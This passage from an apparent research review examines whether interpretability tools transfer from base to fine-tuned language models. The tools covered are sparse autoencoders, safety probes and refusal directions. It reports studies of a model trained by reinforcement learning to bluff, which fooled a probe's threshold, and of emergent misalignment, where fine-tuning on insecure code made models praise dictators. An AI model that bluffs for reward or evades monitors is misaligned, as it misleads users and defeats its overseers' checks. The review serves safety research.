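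The updated dictionaries sometimes reconstructed activations well without recovering the individual features. In Pythia, a probe that used all the features of the updated dictionary could still extract the relevant information, but probes limited to the best one or two features remained worse than in the models trained on real text. The linear case shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature fires on French and another on legal text. If an update rotates both directions by 45° within the plane they span, the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly as before, but each feature responds to a mixture of French and legal text. In Gemma, the updated features showed no consistent loss of this kind.

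A low-compute update like the one for Mistral may therefore restore a dictionary's scores while making its old labels wrong. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the updated features were as interpretable as those of a new dictionary.

### Whether LoRA creates new features

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* argues that LoRA writes features geometrically separate from the base model's, and that safety audits using base-model dictionaries may miss them. If this were right, LoRA would be worse for those dictionaries than the developers' own chat training appears to be.

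The study trained LoRA updates of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. For each token it subtracted the base activation from the adapted one:

$$h_\Delta = h_{\text{adapted}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

It then trained new dictionaries on these differences, each with 16,384 features, and compared their directions with those of the matching Gemma Scope dictionary, which is the same size. The cosine similarity between each new feature and the closest old one averaged about 0.071. The study compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions and concludes that the alignment is very weak.

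Zero is the expected similarity for a single random pair, but the study took the largest of 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, the similarity between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx 0.0167$$

The largest of 16,384 such values is typically 3.93 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.066. The reported medians lie between 0.0655 and 0.0671, which is about the level expected by chance.

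For its second measure, the study compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary. It calculated the principal angles between them, which are 0° for shared directions and 90° for perpendicular ones, and reports 73.7°. This is close to what random subspaces would give. Their average squared cosine is $256/3584 = 1/14$, which corresponds to an angle of 74.5°, and the plain average of their angles is 76.6°.

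| Measure | Random directions | Reported for LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Closest old feature, median similarity | 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.067 |
| Closest old feature, mean similarity | 0.066 | 0.070 to 0.071 |
| Mean principal angle | 76.6° | 73.7° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 75% | 66% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

So the new features are about as close to the old ones as random directions would be, or slightly closer. This is consistent with the claim that LoRA's features are new, because a new feature could be no closer to the base dictionary's features than a random direction is. But the same would be true of a feature that had learned nothing. A dictionary's features start as random directions, and those that rarely or never fire during training tend to stay near where they started. At least half of the 16,384 features are indistinguishable from random directions by this measure,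 and only 10 to 42 fire on a typical token.

Between 0.2 and 0.6% of the features, or roughly 40 to 100, do resemble old ones. Their similarity was above 0.3, which is 18 standard deviations from zero and would almost never happen by chance. If these are the features that fire most, the conclusion would be close to the opposite of the study's.

The study also lacks, as it acknowledges, a comparison between two dictionaries trained on the same base model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* made this comparison for a vision model. The median similarity between a feature and the closest feature in a rerun was 0.395, and 29% of features had a match above 0.7. Matching features one to one also understates how much two dictionaries share. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) transferred maps of how features influence each other between dictionaries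 trained with different seeds. One-to-one matching scored 0.22, where 1 is a perfect transfer, and matching each feature to a combination of up to 32 others scored 0.57. Two reruns are still much more alike than the LoRA and base dictionaries were, but the reruns in these studies were trained on the same kind of activations, while the LoRA dictionaries were trained on differences between activations.

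The study's third argument is that Gemma Scope reconstructs the differences very badly, with a relative error between 1.13 and 2.46. This error is the length of $h_\Delta - \hat h_\Delta$ divided by the length of $h_\Delta$. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are therefore less accurate than always returning zero, which would give an error of 1.

The likely reason has little to do with LoRA. Gemma Scope learned to reconstruct whole activations, and its decoder adds the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ to every output, even when the input is only a small difference. If it added a constant vector of length $B$, roughly at right angles to the difference, and contributed nothing else, the relative error would be

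$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{B^2}{\lVert h_\Delta\rVert^2}}$$

We can solve this for $B$ using the reported errors and average lengths. At layer 5, all four ranks give a value between 40 and 43, although the errors themselves range from 2.15 to 2.46. At layer 22, all four give a value between 49 and 51. A constant offset thus explains nearly all of the variation between ranks at these layers. (It fits less well at layers 32 and 38, where the implied length rises with rank.)

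The new dictionaries reconstructed unseen differences with errors of 0.34 to 0.65, so LoRA's changes have some regular structure. The study didn't test whether an old dictionary misses that structure when given whole activations, which are what an auditor would pass through it. It also didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA sometimes adds intruder dimensions to weight matrices, which is a reason to expect the two to differ. The study's LoRA models gave the same outputs as the base model on its test prompts, so it could not check whether any of the supposedly new features affect behaviour.

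## Whether probes and linear directions carry over

A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones often works about as well after fine-tuning as before, even though it relies on a single direction and should get worse if fine-tuning rotates that direction. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of directions, so it can lose a few without much damage to its scores.

### Why a probe can survive a rotation

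A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $b$ is a constant. Changes in $x$ at right angles to $w$ do not affect the score. Suppose activations average (0, 0) on harmless prompts and (2, 0) on harmful ones, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The average scores are then 0 and 2. If fine-tuning moves only the harmful average, to (2, 1.2), the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one turns by 31°, but the average scores do not change.

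A new probe fitted to the adapted model could do better, because the two groups are now 2.33 apart instead of 2. The old probe captures 2/2.33 of that distance, or 86%, which is the cosine of 31°. The same holds in general if both groups spread out equally, by $\sigma$, in every direction. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one in the adapted model, and measure the separation $d'$ between the groups in units of their spread. The best possible probe looks along $\delta$ and gets $d' = \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$. An old probe whose weights have length 1 and lie at an angle $\theta$ to $\delta$ gets

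$$d'_{\text{old}} = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sigma} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert \cos\theta}{\sigma} = d' \cos\theta$$

The old probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the available separation, which is 87% at 30°, 71% at 45° and nothing at 90°. Real activations spread more along some directions than others. If they spread less along the old probe's direction than along the new one, the old probe keeps more than $\cos\theta$, and if they spread more, it keeps less.

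Published results usually give the AUC instead of the separation, but one can convert between them. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt 2$, both in units of that spread. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt 2\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

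Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-14B, a newly trained probe has an AUC of 0.923, which corresponds to a separation of $1.414 \times 1.426 = 2.02$. The base model's probe, applied unchanged, has an AUC of 0.903 and a separation of $1.414 \times 1.299 = 1.84$, or 91% of the new probe's separation. The direction has turned by 31.2°, so the formula predicts that the base model's probe would keep 86%.

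If the formula were exact, the old probe's AUC would have been 0.889. A probe can thus lose a seventh of its separation while its AUC falls by only about 0.03, so a small change in AUC doesn't mean the direction is unchanged.

### Base-model probes on distilled and chat models

The Qwen figures come from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe, unchanged, to two models made from the same base. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

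The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in a question about killing a Python process and in one about killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each probe on a group excluded from its training data. All models received the raw text, without a chat template, so the tokens were identical before and after adaptation. The "safety direction" below is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones.

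| Base model | Adapted model | Old probe on base (AUC) | Old probe on adapted | New probe on adapted | Rotation of safety direction | Separation kept | Predicted by cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 88% | 82% |
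| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 99% | 96% |

(The shares kept are averages over the eight groups, so they differ slightly from what the average AUCs would give.)

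The old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, although the safety direction had turned by 17° to 35°. The old probe stayed accurate partly because the adapted models separated the two kinds of prompt a little better than their base models did. In all eight rows, the new probe on the adapted model has a higher AUC than the old probe on the base model. An engineer who compares the old probe only with its earlier AUC would see an improvement on the Llama chat model, from 0.908 to 0.925, and miss that a new probe reaches 0.948.

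Under distillation, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the angle predicts in all four families. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation went into directions that the probe ignores. I don't put much weight on this pattern, because each percentage is uncertain by at least 11 points and the chat models show no consistent difference. The formula also describes the safety direction, while the probes used logistic regression, which gives somewhat different weights. Still, the angle was clearly a poor guide to how much performance the probes lost, since AUC barely changed for the probes whose safety directions had turned furthest.

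Comparing the weights of the two probes would have been even more misleading. The cosine similarity between an old probe and a new one trained on the distilled model was only 0.67 to 0.77, but two probes trained on the same model would also differ. Tsatsos did not measure by how much, so these figures don't show how much of the difference distillation caused.

Tsatsos provides a better baseline for the safety direction: 38 control directions built in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it is longer than the median, and all 35 ways of dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. Distillation rotated most of these by about as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the prompt-length direction further than the safety direction in every family. Most directions in these models apparently rotate by 30° to 35° under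 distillation, so there is no sign that it had a special effect on the safety direction.

The main result is somewhat uncertain. The reported intervals are too narrow because the eight test groups share most of their training data, and even these intervals include a loss of up to 0.045 in one distilled model. The result does hold on other prompts from the benchmark OR-Bench, where the old probes' AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 1,319 requests that sound harmful but are not and 655 that the benchmark's moderation judged toxic.

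### What the surviving probe reads, and where its threshold goes

A probe that mostly reacts to alarming words should survive fine-tuning easily, because fine-tuning doesn't change the words in the prompt. Tsatsos therefore trained a classifier on the text alone, broken into sequences of three to five characters. On XSTest, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On the OR-Bench prompts, it reached 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.20 in Qwen2.5-32B to 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the Llama model, survival on OR-Bench is weak evidence that a representation of harm carried over, because what survived may mostly represent how dangerous a request sounds.

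The probes' thresholds carried over much less well than their ranking of prompts. At the default threshold, the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled models. The AUC changed by no more than 0.042, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well, but their scores had shifted. Shire and Kim saw the same pattern in their frozen probes.

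Changing the prompts hurt detection even more than changing the model did. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts in the same base models. Anyone who reuses a probe should reset its threshold in the model it will monitor, using prompts like those it will be used on. This requires labelled examples, and with those, training a new probe takes little extra work.

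### Probes after reinforcement learning

Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but dropped them from the study because they had hardly changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Because the models changed so little, this is not evidence that probes survive reinforcement learning. Verma describes similarly small changes in the weights, with no weight moving by even 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights in either the LoRA run or the full fine-tuning run.

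Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide the missing test, using reinforcement learning that completely changed a model's behaviour. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with a certificate that a checker accepted. When the reward for "underivable" was too low, the model learned to call most or all underivable goals derivable.

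Before this training, which updated all parameters, they had fitted a probe at layer 27 that told derivable from underivable puzzles with 99% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff:

| | Models that stayed honest | Models that learned to bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, underivable puzzles | −18 to −9 | +2 to +13 |
| AUC of the old probe | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
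| Underivable puzzles the old threshold calls derivable | few | 55 to 98% |

The probe labels a puzzle "derivable" when its score is above 0. In the bluffing models, derivable puzzles still scored higher than the others, at +22 to +27, so the probe would have worked with a new threshold. With the threshold left at 0, its labels mostly matched the models' bluffs.

The probe could have learned to detect either the true answer or the model's own answer, because the base model answered most puzzles honestly and the two nearly always coincided in the training data. Once the two differed, the scores moved towards the model's answer, but their order still followed the true answer. The probe seems to have been detecting some of both, which nobody could have found out from the base model alone. Bottman and Oblomkov used one small model and one synthetic task, though they saw a similar result on harder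 puzzles, where the AUC in the bluffing models was 0.895 to 0.953. They also cite a parallel result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model stopped saying "I don't know" but probes from its base model could still pick out the questions it couldn't answer.

Retraining a probe can hide how fine-tuning affected the original. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found that a probe refitted after reinforcement learning was as accurate as the original but pointed in a different direction. This leaves open whether the original probe would still work.

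A developer might also reward a model for getting a good score from the probe. Whether the probe still works after this training depends on where the score comes from. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues had a frozen copy of the base model read the text and supply the probe's score as a reward. The size of the activations in the trained Llama model stayed within 3% of the base, and monitoring remained close to normal, although Mistral lost more in its last layers. When they trained directly through the probe, the activations grew until many tokens fell outside the range that the training penalty covered, and a good probe score then no longer meant much. Even with the frozen copy, long training produced moralizing passages and repeated refusals, so a working probe did not guarantee a useful model.

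### Truthfulness carries over better than refusal

The probes discussed so far detect properties of a prompt or a puzzle. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared one such property with a behaviour that developers train into chat models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version, and a version another developer made from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning. They repeated most of the work on Mistral-7B.

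The truthfulness probe was a direction, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, at the last token of the prompt. It was built from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On the Instruct model, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher in accuracy than the Instruct model's own probe. On statements about which country a city is in, for instance, the base model's probe got 95.9% right and the Instruct model's got 94.7%.

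They also used the direction to steer the models. Adding it to a model's activations should change the model's answer to a false statement from FALSE to TRUE, and subtracting it should do the reverse. They scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). In the Instruct model, the scores for the base model's direction and the Instruct model's own direction differed by at most 0.04 on every set of statements. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because it shows that later layers still respond to the base model's direction as they did before fine-tuning.

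Refusal came out differently. Du, Li and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in each model, and found a very low cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the two adapted models. They then added each direction to the activations while the models answered harmless requests, which the models almost never refuse by themselves. The table gives the share of those requests that each model refused:

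| Direction taken from | Added to base | Added to supervised model | Added to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Supervised model | – | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct | – | – | 100% |

They conclude that refusal directions have limited transfer from base to adapted models. The 8% supports this, but the 85% does not, since the base direction caused refusals more effectively in the supervised model than in the base model it came from. It hardly reduced the supervised model's refusals of harmful requests, however. Transfer evidently depends on the adapted model and on whether the direction is used to cause refusals or prevent them.

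The 98% is surprising because two developers trained the supervised and Instruct models separately from the same base, on different data. Their refusal directions are still close to interchangeable in this test, so either the base model is already biased toward a certain direction for refusals, or something that both training sets share produces it.

The low similarity that Du, Li and colleagues found for refusal does not show that a base model's probe for harmful requests will fail on the chat model. Tsatsos found that the safety direction turned by only 24° between the same two Llama models. Both studies subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, but they choose token positions differently. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, where the activations mainly reflect the content of the request. Du, Li and colleagues searched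 all layers and token positions for the direction with the strongest effect on refusals, which favours places where the activations reflect what the model is about to do. If the search selected different layers in the two models, that may also explain part of the low similarity.

Other findings from the base model held up well. Du, Li and colleagues used activation patching to locate where the models store facts, and in the Llama family the maps for the base and adapted models correlated at about 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. Patching the base model's activations into the adapted models worked, but the reverse often failed. The adapted models could thus still use the old representations of facts, but had developed new ones that the base model could not use. The neurons that regulate a model's confidence were also mostly the same, so they can't explain why chat models are more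 confident than their bases.

### Refusal under different training objectives

Released chat models differ in their data, their objectives and much else. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained their own models from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They applied three kinds of full fine-tuning separately to each base model: ordinary supervised fine-tuning; reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, which put a chain of reasoning about safety before each answer; and ORPO, a form of preference training that used pairs of better and worse answers.

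In all three base models, each kind of training produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were always closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. These two methods also had similar effects on the direction's strength in Llama and Qwen, where it peaked in layers 22 to about 30. After reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually through the network instead.

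Whether 0.72 is low depends on how consistently a refusal direction can be measured. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, estimated it repeatedly in one unchanged model. Small random samples from the same pool of prompts gave directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 to the reference. Directions from their training pool had a similarity of only 0.84 to one built from hand-picked prompts, and 0.70 to one built from XSTest. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 256 pairs of prompts for every model, so 0.96 is the fairer comparison and 0.72 looks like a real difference. But a similarity of 0.7 between two papers' refusal directions could come entirely from their choice of prompts.

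Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the components behind refusal by patching activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They patched whole layers first, then the MLPs and the most promising attention heads in the five most important layers. In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented training, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training, though the one in layer 31 worked against refusal after reasoning-augmented training. Which components matter therefore depends on the base model as well as the training objective.

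Some of these differences are less reliable than others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma had a correlation of 0.93 for reasoning-augmented training, but only 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO. Those last two rankings are too unstable to tell us much about which components changed. In Qwen, all the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90. Running the same Gemma model twice changed its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts from refusal to compliance. The study didn't repeat training with another random seed, so we can't tell how much of the difference between objectives would also appear between two runs of the same objective.

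The comparison between objectives is also imperfectly matched. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had about 11,000 prompts, while the other two had 20,000. The resulting models also refuse at very different rates. On one benchmark, the Llama models gave harmful answers to 34% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after reasoning-augmented training and 1% after ORPO. A change in direction could partly reflect how strongly a model learned to refuse, not just which objective it was trained on.

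Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five published versions of OLMo-2 1B: the base model, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct version. The base model had little refusal behaviour and no direction that controlled it. The model had such a direction after supervised fine-tuning, and from then on the refusal directions remained closely aligned with the final one at every layer, although the supervised version responded less strongly to interventions on the direction. The stages differ in data and length as well as objective, so the comparison doesn't show what any one of them does by itself.

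A model's refusal direction can drift during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models that already refused harmful requests, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, on logical reasoning and ordinary dialogue. The refusal direction moved in every model, most sharply in the first epoch and strongly in the layers near the output. To test whether the drift mattered, they added a training penalty on changes in each activation's component along the original direction, $r \cdot x$. A moderate penalty reduced the drift and preserved more refusals without hurting performance on the new task, while a strong one interfered with learning.

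This supports the idea that the drift contributes to the loss of refusals, though such a penalty also limits how far the activations can move overall. The penalty might also be useful for monitoring. It holds fixed the score of a probe with weights $r$, so it should protect the probe's threshold as well as its ranking. Du, Fan and colleagues developed it to preserve refusals, but it would be easy to test on a probe.

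### Why some directions may carry over better

Du, Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between truthfulness and refusal to when a model learns each one. Pretraining teaches a model to represent whether a statement is true, and later training puts little pressure on that representation to change. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests in their test, so later training has to build most of the refusal behavior. This explanation is plausible, but truthfulness and refusal differ in other ways that could produce the same result.

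Developers train chat models to refuse but rarely train them to label simple statements as true or false, so a direction may move because training acts on it, no matter when the model first learned it. Duan's probes for harmful requests fit this explanation better than the pretraining one. They read a property that the model already represented. The probes held up after training on privacy rewriting but degraded after training on safety data.

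Another difference is that the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the model, while a refusal is something the model does. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, show how much this can matter in a harder kind of transfer, moving probes between six models from four unrelated families. They used 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences to find the rotation that best matched one model's activations to another's. Probes for properties of the input kept 94 to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. Probes for sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, did much worse. Their AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression, and from 0.78 to 0.71 for probes based on the difference between the two class averages.

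Part of this loss has nothing to do with directions, because the models are not sycophantic on the same prompts. Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the drop for the simpler probes to such disagreement and 69% to a worse direction. On the subset of prompts where the user's stated view was wrong for both models, disagreement explained nearly all of it. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. If it changes which requests a model refuses, a probe that still detects what made the base model refuse will look broken when one grades it on the new model's behaviour. (The simpler probes also transferred as well as or better than logistic regression on all of the main tasks, which is a reason to prefer them for a probe that has to outlast its model.)

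The OLMo checkpoints are evidence against the strict form of the pretraining explanation. Refusal was absent at the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction that supervised fine-tuning created survived preference training and reinforcement learning. To survive, a property may only need to exist before the adaptation, provided the adaptation does not work against it. In the experiments of Du, Fan and colleagues, the new training data contained nothing to maintain refusals, and the refusal direction drifted.

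Labunets also offers an account of where a refusal direction comes from. Suppose that a refusal begins with the token $r$. The gradient of the training loss for that token, with respect to the last layer's activation, is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the model uses to turn an activation into a score for token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives to that token. Training moves the activation against the gradient, towards $w_r$ and away from the tokens that the model had expected. If most refusals in the training data start with the same word, all harmful prompts get a push in roughly the same direction. In OLMo, at a middle layer, the main axis of these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring its sign. Random directions in a model of this size would typically reach about 0.02.

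This could explain two of the earlier results. The vector $w_r$ comes from the base model, so two developers whose refusals both begin with "I can't" would push their models the same way, and their refusal directions would be interchangeable. Reasoning-augmented training would give a different direction because its answers begin with reasoning whether or not the request is harmful, and any refusal comes later. Nobody has tested either explanation. One test would be to train two copies of a base model to refuse the same requests with different opening words, then swap their directions.

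Testing the pretraining explanation requires base models that were pretrained on different data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six such versions of a model, which differ in the final part of pretraining and then go through the same later training. Their refusal rates were close after supervised fine-tuning but diverged under preference training, and the version with safety data in pretraining refused harmful requests most consistently. These results measure behaviour, so the refusal direction would still need to be extracted before and after the later training to show whether it carries over better in the version with safety data, as the pretraining explanation predicts. The opposite experiment would train a model directly to judge whether statements are true or false. If its truthfulness direction then moved as much as refusal directions do, the target of the training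 would matter more than when the property first appeared.

The studies that tested probes or directions varied the objective, the data or the base model, but not which parameters could change. Verma compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, but measured how far the weights moved, not whether a probe still worked. Nguyen and colleagues and Bottman and Oblomkov used full fine-tuning for every model, Duan used LoRA for every model, and the released chat models were tuned with whatever method their developers chose. The literature therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to work better after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, or the reverse. Either of the proposed experiments could settle this with little extra work by training each model twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and applying the same frozen probe to both versions.

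## A case where LoRA and full fine-tuning differ: emergent misalignment

Researchers have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on identical data for one internal direction, which is associated with emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that LoRA on insecure code produced emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same code almost never did.

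Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with code that had undisclosed security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the models must have learned something besides how to write bad code.

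To measure the effect, researchers usually have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that Betley's group saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

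### The case for a shared direction

A popular explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous character before fine-tuning, and that harmful examples strengthen it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gave early evidence for this by finding a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that predicted and controlled the misbehaviour. If the explanation is right, a direction found in one misaligned model should also work in others.

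In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction from a rank-1 LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by subtracting average activations. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made that model misbehave. Removing it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tune it came from and in two other fine-tunes of the same model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with three new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They did so with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the effect isn't unique to LoRA.

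Later studies support the idea of shared structure, though not a single direction. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Removing the shared part from the activations throughout training on harmful data lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from that data in general. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona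 Features*, compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and steering individual features could induce or reverse misalignment.

There is also some evidence that the same components are involved. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports data. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head's output moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, while random lists would share about 0.001 heads on average. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial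 model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The overlap is less surprising than the chance figure suggests, because they estimated all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, and so were looking for much the same direction each time.

Soligo, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir studied only LoRA fine-tunes, so their agreement doesn't show whether full fine-tuning uses the same direction.

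### The same insecure code under both methods

Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code, using LoRA at rank 32 in one set of runs and full fine-tuning in another. (Their LoRA was a variant that scales the update by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$.) The starting weights, prompt format, batch size and number of steps were the same. As a control, they also trained models on safe answers to the same coding requests. They then put Betley's eight questions to each model 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that were misaligned after training on insecure code:

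| Random seed | Instruct, LoRA | Instruct, full | Base, LoRA | Base, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.12 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.62 | 1.75 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.75 | 3.12 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.00 | 1.62 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 to 4 pooled | 3.41 | 0.34 | 1.84 | 0.06 |

LoRA gave the higher rate with every seed, in both versions of the model. But with seed 4, the two instruct models differed by only one answer out of 800, and the LoRA model was no worse than its control. The LoRA rate ranged from 0.12 to 5.50% across seeds, which is a wider spread than its average difference from the full fine-tuning rate, so a study with a single seed could easily have missed the effect. The comparison of circuits in Goat and FLoat was not repeated with different seeds.

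In the main runs, full fine-tuning used twice LoRA's learning rate, a different training script and different hardware. Drake and Eberstadt therefore repeated LoRA with the full fine-tuning script and learning rate, using one seed. The instruct model still gave misaligned answers 3.50% of the time after LoRA, compared with 0.12% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 2.75% and 0.00%.

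A bigger complication is that the fully fine-tuned model answered most questions with code, which gives it little opportunity to express misaligned views. With seed 0, only 87 of the instruct model's 800 answers were coherent prose. One of those (1.1%) was misaligned, compared with 6.1% of the LoRA model's coherent prose answers. If full fine-tuning had the same underlying rate, we would see at most one misaligned answer in 87 about 3% of the time. The gap is probably real, but this run alone is weak evidence. A run at half the learning rate is more convincing, because the fully fine-tuned model then gave 429 coherent prose answers and only 7 of them (1.6%) were misaligned. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of prose answers to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of those were misaligned.

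### The rank ladder

If LoRA has this effect because of its low rank, models trained at higher ranks should behave more like fully fine-tuned ones. They did in the instruct model, where the rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Among coherent prose answers, the rate fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, so the decline isn't just due to more answers being in code. Drake and Eberstadt ran each rank once.

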